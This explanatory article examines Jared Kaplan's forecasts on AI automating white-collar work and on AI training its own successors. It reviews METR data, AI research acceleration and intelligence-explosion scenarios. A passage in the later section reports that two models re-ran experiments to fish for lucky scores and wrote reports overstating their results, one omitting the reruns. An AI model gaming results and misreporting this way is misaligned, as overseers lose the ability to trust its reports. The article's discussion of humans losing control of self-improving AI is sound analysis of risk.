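# Jared Kaplan's forecasts on white-collar automation and on letting AI train its successors

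## What did Jared Kaplan predict, and when?

Jared Kaplan, an American theoretical physicist, is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In an interview that The Guardian published on 2 December 2025, he forecast that AI would be capable of "most white-collar work" in two to three years. He also said that, between 2027 and 2030, humanity would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors.

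### From physics to Anthropic

Kaplan received his doctorate from Harvard in 2009, with a thesis in quantum gravity, and has been a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. He joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2019. In January 2020 he and his colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, his best-known work among AI researchers. They found that a language model improves steadily as its developers increase its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. The improvement follows a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Each doubling of the computing power, for example, lowers the model's error in predicting text by about the same percentage, so developers can estimate how well a bigger model will predict text before they build it.

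That curve measures error in predicting text. Kaplan's forecasts about work also depend on how much reducing that error helps a model do an accountant's job, which the curve does not measure.

He also co-authored the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and worked on Codex, the company's programming model. In January 2021 he and a group of colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic. As Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), one special share carries 50.1% of the shareholders' votes, and Kaplan is one of the seven people who decide how to cast them. Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), which cites Forbes, each of the seven then held shares worth more than $20 billion.

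Kaplan already had a reason to want people to think AI powerful when he spoke to The Guardian, though Anthropic was still a private company. Landymore raised this objection in *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*, an article for the technology site Futurism, arguing that doomsaying in the AI industry is "its own form of hype". That is a fair reason not to take the forecasts on authority, but it has no bearing on whether they are true. Kaplan attached dates to them, so readers can eventually check.

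In October 2024 Anthropic also made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. The title comes from the company's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards and reporting to what its models can do. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. It also promised to appoint an officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The officer decides which safety assessments and precautions a new model needs before its release. Kaplan still held the post in August 2025, a little over three months before the interview.

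The policy has changed a good deal since. In its public version log, Anthropic (2026) describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Earlier, in March 2025, the company split its threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels, one for AI that can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and one for AI that can dramatically speed up AI progress. So when Kaplan talked to The Guardian about AI training its successors, Anthropic's own rules already required it to watch for that.

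### The forecasts of 2024 and early 2025

On 5 June 2024 Kaplan gave a half-hour talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, by video link to a meeting at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In the abstract (Kaplan, 2024), he promised to explain why it was "plausible" that AI systems would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade.

The title and the abstract make different claims. The title refers to human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The abstract covers only theoretical physics, but it sets a high bar there, since a system that is better than humans at theoretical physics has to find new results, and Kaplan knows at first hand how hard that is. (He returned to the prospects of physicists in January 2026.) However, "plausible" is a weak claim, because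 a person can call an outcome plausible and still think it will probably not happen.

Ten months later he sounded surer. On 1 April 2025 he appeared on the podcast of Azeem Azhar, a writer on technology. According to the description of the episode, *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (Azhar, 2025), Kaplan explained why human-level AI was now likely to arrive in two to three years instead of by 2030. That meant between April 2027 and April 2028. The end of 2030 was almost six years away, so he had cut the remaining wait by about half or more. His forecast had also changed from "plausible" to "likely", and from physics to intellectual work in general. However, "likely" may be the podcast's word and not Kaplan's, because it comes from a summary written to advertise the episode.

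The same description suggests what had changed his mind. It cites "thinking time", a feature that lets Claude work on a problem for longer before it answers, and models' growing ability to handle tasks that would take a person hours or days. AI researchers measure the second trend by a model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This measure is useful for comparing models, but it overstates their ability to do someone's job, since few firms would keep an employee who failed at half of their assignments.

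### What he told The Guardian

Robert Booth's Guardian interview is mostly about whether to let AI train itself, described in the headline as "the biggest decision yet". Very little of it covers the forecast about office work.

Kaplan was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains a more capable successor, which then does the same. As he described it to the paper, people build an AI that is about as smart as they are, or smarter. That AI makes a much smarter one, which then helps to make one that is smarter again. "You don't know where you end up," he said. People in the field call a very rapid rise in capability of this kind an intelligence explosion. Kaplan called the choice to allow this process "an extremely high-stakes decision", and the dangers he named were a loss of human control and people misusing very powerful systems.

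As Landymore points out, AI was already helping to train AI at the time. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of an existing larger one and comes close to matching it, but people set up the process. Kaplan worried about a process with no people involved, in which each model outperforms the one before.

He was not gloomy about all this. In the best case as Landymore relays it, the explosion produces an AGI that equals or surpasses human intellect and brings people scientific and medical advances. Kaplan was also optimistic about alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour accord with human intentions and interests. (On its own website, in Anthropic's *Research*, the company gives its alignment team the job of ensuring that future models remain "helpful, honest, and harmless".)

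Kaplan also said that his six-year-old son would never be better than AI at schoolwork such as essays or maths exams. *Anthropic Scientist Warns*, an account of the interview in the Indian newspaper The Hans India, also includes the remark. This claim is easier to defend than the one about office work, because exam questions are fully specified and have known answers, while much office work is less clearly defined and harder to mark. It also doesn't depend on a specific date, since Kaplan is right if AI is ahead by the time the boy finishes school and stays ahead.

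Kaplan acknowledged that he could be wrong about the whole trend and that progress might level off. "Maybe the best AI ever is the AI that we have right now," he said, but he added that Anthropic expected AI to keep getting better. He gave no probability for either outcome.

The Guardian quoted Kaplan directly only on the phrase "most white-collar work" in his forecast about office work. "Capable of doing" and "two to three years" are the reporter's paraphrase, as are the years 2027 and 2030 for the decision. There is no particular reason to doubt the paraphrase, which fits what Kaplan had told Azhar. But the exact sense of "capable" can't settle an argument about this forecast, because Kaplan may not have used that word.

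In the December 2025 interview, Kaplan said AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, which means between December 2027 and December 2028. On the podcast in April 2025, he had said human-level AI was two to three years away, which meant April 2028 at the latest. The December forecast looks like the smaller claim, since an AI that can do roughly all intellectual work can presumably do most office work. Taken literally, then, his forecast slipped by eight months in eight months. It seems more likely that "two to three years" was a round figure both times. Still, a forecast that stays the same distance away each time the forecaster repeats it can never be proved wrong, so it is worth holding this one to December 2028.

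The 2027–2030 range is a forecast of when people will have to choose whether to let AI train its successors, and it leaves open what they will choose. It could prove wrong if AI were still nowhere near able to train a successor by the end of 2030, or if the process began without anyone having clearly decided on it.

### How the wording changed

Landymore kept close to the original on office work, writing that AI "will be able to do" most of it. But he introduced this by saying that Kaplan seemed to agree with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI could take over half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Kaplan's forecast, as The Guardian reported it, is about what AI will be able to do, so one can accept it without accepting Amodei's warning about job losses.

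The Hans India went further with its headline, "AI Could Replace Most White-Collar Jobs Within Three Years". The article itself describes AI becoming competent enough to handle most white-collar work, which is a reasonable paraphrase. The headline's "could" is more cautious than The Guardian's version, in which AI will be capable, but the rest is much bolder because it changes doing work to replacing jobs. The article attributes the interview only to "a popular publication", so readers could not easily look up the original.

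Suppose, for example, that by December 2028 AI can do 60% of the hours of every office job, and each job still needs a person for the other 40%. Kaplan's forecast would then be true on a natural reading, because AI could do most white-collar work. Yet AI could not take over any of those jobs entirely. The forecast also doesn't cover what employers would do. They might cut staff anyway and share the remaining work among fewer people, or keep everyone and get more done. They might also make little use of AI because of its price, its mistakes or the law.

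The forecast is vague even about capability. "Most" could refer to hours of work, kinds of task or whole occupations, and if it means occupations, the imaginary case above would count as a failure. Kaplan also didn't say how reliable the AI would have to be. Someone who counts a task as done when a model succeeds half the time will consider the forecast fulfilled well before someone who requires the error rate of a competent professional.

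The forecast about self-training also changed between reports. In The Guardian's version, people must decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI train its successors. In The Hans India's version, those are the years when AI systems "begin actively contributing" to the development of their successors, which is a far lower standard. That standard was met before 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was already seeing signs of AI helping to speed up research and development. In the same week Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model "fully training its successor" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

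## How likely is AI to be able to do most white-collar work by 2028?

By the end of 2028, AI will probably be able to do most office tasks that someone can specify clearly and check afterwards. It will probably not be able to do most office jobs from start to finish as reliably as a competent professional, because those jobs also depend on judgement and on knowing how a particular organisation works. Kaplan is more confident. He explained why in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young founders at an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator in June 2025, half a year before the Guardian interview.

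### Why Kaplan expects it

Developers train a model such as Claude in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Kaplan's scaling laws cover pre-training. For reinforcement learning, he cited Andy Jones, a researcher working alone, perhaps with a single graphics chip, who trained a series of programs to play Hex, a board game somewhat simpler than Go. Their playing strength rose in straight lines as Jones added computing power. Kaplan concluded that progress doesn't depend on brilliant researchers, because the field has found a dependable method and is "turning that crank".

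To connect training with work, Kaplan cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of tasks models could complete, known as their time horizon, was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, he said, models would move from tasks that take hours to ones that take days, weeks and months, and millions of models working together might eventually do the work of whole organisations.

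Someone in the audience asked why steady gains from scaling should make task length grow exponentially. Kaplan said he didn't know, but he guessed that long tasks depend on a model noticing and correcting its own mistakes. For example, a model that makes one fatal mistake in every hundred steps, on average, has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, because 0.99 to the power of 69 is about 0.5. If it learns to catch half of those mistakes, it has an even chance of completing a 138-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, so task length would grow exponentially if the error rate fell by a steady percentage each month.

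Kaplan thought the missing pieces were "relatively simple". Models needed organisational knowledge, meaning the context someone picks up over years at a company, and enough memory to keep track of a long task. They also needed better training for fuzzy work. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests, but rewarding good jokes or good taste in research is much harder. In the worst case, he said, people could keep building longer and harder training tasks for each kind of work. He hoped that AI supervisors would instead give feedback along the way. Some results, such as getting tenure, take six or seven years, which is too long to wait when training a model.

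The scaling laws don't predict when these problems will be solved, so this part of Kaplan's argument rests on his judgement as a researcher. He is also slow to doubt the trend. When the interviewer asked what would persuade him that the curve was changing, he said he would first suspect a fault in the training, because that had so often been the explanation in the past.

### How far the trend would go by 2028

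The time horizon has since grown faster than the trend he cited. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so doubling every seven months would have brought it to only about seven hours. METR now estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

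Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and going to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in about September 2027 and year-long tasks in about October 2028. At seven months per doubling, they would reach them in mid-2028 and mid-2030. By December 2028, the deadline for Kaplan's forecast, models could complete a year-long project half the time on the fast trend. On the slow trend, they could do the same for a project of a month or two.

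METR (2026) judged in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that AI was speeding up AI research, and the fast trend may last if this continues. Measurement errors would not change the projected dates much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the fast rate that would move the projected dates by only about four months.

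Extending the trend has also worked fairly well so far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Given November's figure of 27 hours, it seems to have been about right, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

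All these figures are for a 50% success rate. Kaplan told the founders that 70% is good enough for some tasks and that others need 99.9%. If fatal mistakes occur at a constant rate, as in the example of the hundred steps, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of 29 hours and 99.9% of the time on tasks of nearly three hours. Much office work comes in pieces shorter than that, so if the fast trend held for office work, reliability alone would not prevent the forecast from coming true.

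### Work that is hard to check

It is doubtful that the trend holds for office work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Long-serving employees, by contrast, rely on what they already know about the firm. METR's measure therefore leaves out the organisational knowledge that Kaplan said models still lacked.

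METR has also started to test judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports some progress at designing evaluations, with Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

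OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Faisal. The author and investor Ramez Naam quantified the gap using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. He found that models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

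A factor of 41 is a little over five doublings, or about 19 months at the current pace. If office work stays 19 months behind METR's tasks, then in December 2028 AI would succeed at half of the office tasks that take a person about two weeks. That would cover a great deal of office work, but two weeks is much shorter than a year-long project, and the lag could grow.

AI has had more trouble with whole projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI was failing at 95% or more of remote freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, but a complete client project is closer to what Kaplan was forecasting than a self-contained software task is.

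Kaplan named finance and law as open fields for AI, but AI may automate them at different speeds. An accountant can check a set of books against bank statements, so developers can train a model on that work much as they do on code. Legal work can be harder to check, because a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties dispute it years later. Kaplan also noted that law is more regulated and needs an expert's approval.

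Anthropic's staff still expect fast progress. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to US adults for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the average answers as 75% and 28%, and the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The staff know the technology better, but their jobs also suit AI unusually well. The question was about 2030, so even the staff's answers don't show that they expect Kaplan's forecast to come true by 2028.

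*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates for a harder milestone, when AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047. These dates are compatible with Kaplan's forecast, which only requires AI to do most white-collar work as well as a competent worker. But it would be odd for AI to reach that point in 2028 and then need two more decades for the rest, so the survey results count somewhat against him.

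### Will firms use it, and will people lose their jobs?

Even if AI can do the work, firms may be slow to hand it over. Kaplan compared AI with electricity in factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor missed much of the benefit, which came from the slow work of redesigning the factory.

An Anthropic study from March 2026 found a delay of this kind when it compared what language models could do in theory with how people were using Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but that in practice AI was affecting only 33% of them. AI has spread fastest in computer and mathematical occupations. Speeding up a task is also a weaker test than Kaplan's, since a tool can make a task quicker without doing it.

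In December 2025, the Guardian had raised two doubts of its own, that firms were seeing poor returns from AI and that it was producing "workslop", output that looks finished but that a colleague has to fix. Anthropic's later figures about itself bear on both. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) worked six hours for every hour of human work. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they took up new AI tools. Code contributions grew fivefold in half a year, as Zhou reports, and staff undid or deleted the agents' code about as often as code written by people.

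That is good evidence against both doubts at one company, but the company makes and sells the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes that researchers told The Guardian they questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. Wilmers and colleagues also calculated in the study that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for people caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and that the median employee was spending 20% more time in meetings than a year before. So people still have to check AI's output, even where it is good. Kaplan predicted this in 2025, when he said that people would act as managers who "sanity check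 the work".

Jobs at Anthropic have changed mostly through hiring. Between early 2025 and 2026, junior posts fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. About a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. But the company tripled in size in a year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If its technical staff grew in proportion, Anthropic had about twice as many junior employees as before. A company that wasn't growing would have had to reduce its number of junior employees to reach the same percentages.

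National evidence shows a smaller effect on the same group. In the March study, Anthropic's researchers found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to find a job in the occupations most exposed to AI. Switzer's *The kids aren't alright* notes that they found no similar fall among older workers and no broad displacement. The researchers also offered other explanations, such as young people returning to study or staying in their existing jobs. The study came out before most of 2026's models, so the effect may have grown since.

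*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an October poll of more than 7,300 US adults. Optimists about AI's effect on economic growth outnumbered pessimists by 10 points, but pessimists led by about 30 points on job creation. In the Anthropic surveys, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among staff and the public.

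Anthropic's economic scenarios for 2030 differ too much to show how likely AI is to be able to do most white-collar work by 2028. In *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) reported in September that annual US output would reach $33.56 trillion by January 2030 without AI, $34.10 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.34 trillion in the substantial one and $44.44 trillion in the extreme one. AI therefore adds less than 2% to output in the modest scenario and almost a third in the extreme one. Euronews (2026) put the most alarming possibility in its headline, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment*. Survey answers from Anthropic's own staff imply even faster growth, 17.1% in 2030, when entered into the company's economic model, while the public's answers imply 5.4%.

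### Theoretical physics as a test

In January 2026 Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist, told Quanta Magazine that there was a 50% chance of AI mostly replacing theoretical physicists in two or three years, which means by January 2029 at the latest. This forecast was bolder than the one he gave The Guardian because it was about AI replacing people, not just being able to do their work.

Kaplan said in the Y Combinator talk that a theoretical physicist can make progress "just by thinking", and that AI systems working together might do 50 years' worth of theory in days or weeks. They would need no laboratory or clients, but they would need good taste in research, which he listed in the same talk among the things that are hard to train.

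Matthew von Hippel replied on the physics blog 4 gravitons that the timeline for replacing theorists is not technological, which seems right. A bank that can get its spreadsheets done more cheaply has an obvious reason to employ fewer analysts. But theoretical physics has few paying customers, and universities and public funders decide how many theorists there are. They could keep paying theorists after AI had surpassed them, or cut their posts long before.

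AI's results in mathematics during 2026 support Kaplan on the technical side. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns the equations that physicists use for the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the latter of Anthropic, released a proof for the harder case with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). They relied heavily on AI, but they were directing it. (Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of their unpublished work,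 while OpenAI denies having seen it.)

These are proofs, which a computer can check. The question was also decades old, so AI didn't have to come up with it. A theorist who proposes a new law of nature has to choose the question, and may wait years for an experiment to test the law. By 2028 AI may well do most of the calculating and proving in theoretical physics, and perhaps write many of the best papers. But a 50% chance of AI replacing the physicists themselves by January 2029 looks too high, partly because many of them have tenure.

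## What would it mean to let AI train its successors, and what could go wrong?

AI research, like theoretical physics, involves choosing which work is worth doing as well as carrying it out. AI already does much of the carrying out. Letting AI train its successors would mean letting it make the choices too, which is what Kaplan was warning about.

### How AI could take over AI research

To build a better model, researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code for it, try it on small models and judge whether it works. They then use the changes that work in a large, expensive training run. Finally, people test the new model and decide whether to use it.

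AI took over the coding first. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's engineers went from copying snippets out of a chatbot to giving agents hours of work at a time, though the engineers still decided what the code was for.

AI can also run experiments that people choose. A researcher might ask for a faster version of a training program that still passes the same checks, and the model then rewrites the program, times it and tries again. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI announced in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

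If AI also chose the experiments, judged the results and decided what went into the next model, people would no longer be needed to develop new models. Researchers call this closing the loop, because each new model would produce the next one. Kaplan called this closed loop the "ultimate risk" in the Guardian interview.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's process started with a machine far above human level, but Kaplan thought it could start with an AI only about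 as smart as the people who made it.

### Kaplan's argument

His first premise is that such an AI could build a smarter one. This is plausible if the AI can do everything its makers do, since they produce a smarter model every few months. One copy would not be enough, but a developer can run thousands.

The second premise is that the smarter model would help build an even smarter one. That would bring continued improvement, but not necessarily an explosion. Suppose the first new model gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later model gains half as much as the one before. The total gain would never reach 20 points. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so progress will speed up only if the models' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

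Kaplan's third premise is that once people are no longer involved, the good behaviour of the early models doesn't show where the process will lead. Suppose each model has a 95% chance of giving its successor the aims that people intended. After ten rounds, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is only about 60%, and even a thorough check of the first model wouldn't show whether something had.

The 95% is invented, and the real figure could change from one round to the next. More capable models might be better at alignment research and correct their predecessors' mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its essay, but also the opposite one, that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound from model to model and become harder to understand until people lose control. Nobody has run the process, so there is little evidence about which is more likely. This uncertainty doesn't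 undermine Kaplan's premise, because he claimed only that people wouldn't know where they would end up.

Kaplan was optimistic about aligning AI up to the level of human intelligence, but he worried about what would come after. This is probably because people can follow the reasoning of a system about as smart as they are and catch its mistakes or deception. With a much smarter system, they would have to judge work they didn't fully understand.

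But human level is not a sharp limit. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, and people can miss faults in ordinary work when there is too much of it to read. Kaplan's optimism would make more sense if it depended on how well people can check a particular kind of work rather than on how smart the AI is overall.

On the danger of losing control, Kaplan asked whether people would even know what the AIs were doing, and whether the AIs would let people keep agency over their lives. People could lose control without any violence. They might live comfortably in a world where AI made all the important decisions and nobody could overrule it.

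Kaplan worried that someone would misuse a very capable AI to seize power. Alignment doesn't remove this danger and might make it worse, depending on whose intentions the AI follows. An aspiring dictator would much prefer an AI that always obeys its owner to one that sometimes refuses.

Kaplan also worried that AI was advancing too fast for people to absorb the changes and work out what to do. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low.

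### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up development at Anthropic, though by how much is uncertain. The company reports in the June essay that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, and the company thinks that was somewhat too high as well. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the amount of research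 each person was getting done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that on well-specified tasks the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

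The public evidence for this is mostly an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about two years of progress per year at its earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

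METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. That gives outsiders some reason to trust it, although it depends on the companies for access.

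Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress implies a far larger effect on individual researchers, though a doubling may sound modest when Claude writes most of the code. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four requires better methods to contribute three, triple what they did before.

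Finding better methods also takes computing power to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up.

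This calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. With the same equal shares, and without adjusting for ideas running out, an acceleration of 1.3 implies only about 2.6 times the labour, and one of 3 implies 25 times. Staff guesses in informal polls at Anthropic went as high as 12, but METR gave them little weight. It is safer to conclude that AI makes Anthropic's researchers several times as productive than to rely on any particular number.

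### Can AI do the research alone?

AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. Even in October 2026, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's best results come from experiments with a clear score. Before each release, it asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program is, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

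In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the problem people would face with AI smarter than themselves. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so it is only a small reason to extend Kaplan's optimism to AI beyond human level.

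Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

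Fable 5 and Sol both wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't match it.

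Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that were harder to score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to work on each. The agent did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agent's papers and rejected both, with overall scores of two and one out of six.

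The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half their budget. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed direction. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

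Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Both this test and Epoch's also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Still, the agents did poorly at choosing and judging research, which AI would have to take over to develop its successors without people.

Anthropic's evidence on AI judgement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The company asked models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases where the human had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

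### When might the loop close?

Anthropic describes three possible futures in the June essay. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from scaling or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines how fast it improves. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second.

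In the second future, the work people still do limits how fast the whole process can run. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the process would be only ten times as fast. This is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this problem because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, a company gains more by removing the remaining people from the process.

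Anthropic also answers the objection that choosing the right problems matters most. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument that acceleration will continue, but a weaker one that people will become unnecessary, since someone still has to recognise when a line of work has failed, and the agents in both tests were bad at that.

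Forecasters disagree about the date. Clark puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it at over 50%, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, at about 20%. Erdil has long argued that research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on clever researchers, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what a large number of AI researchers could do.

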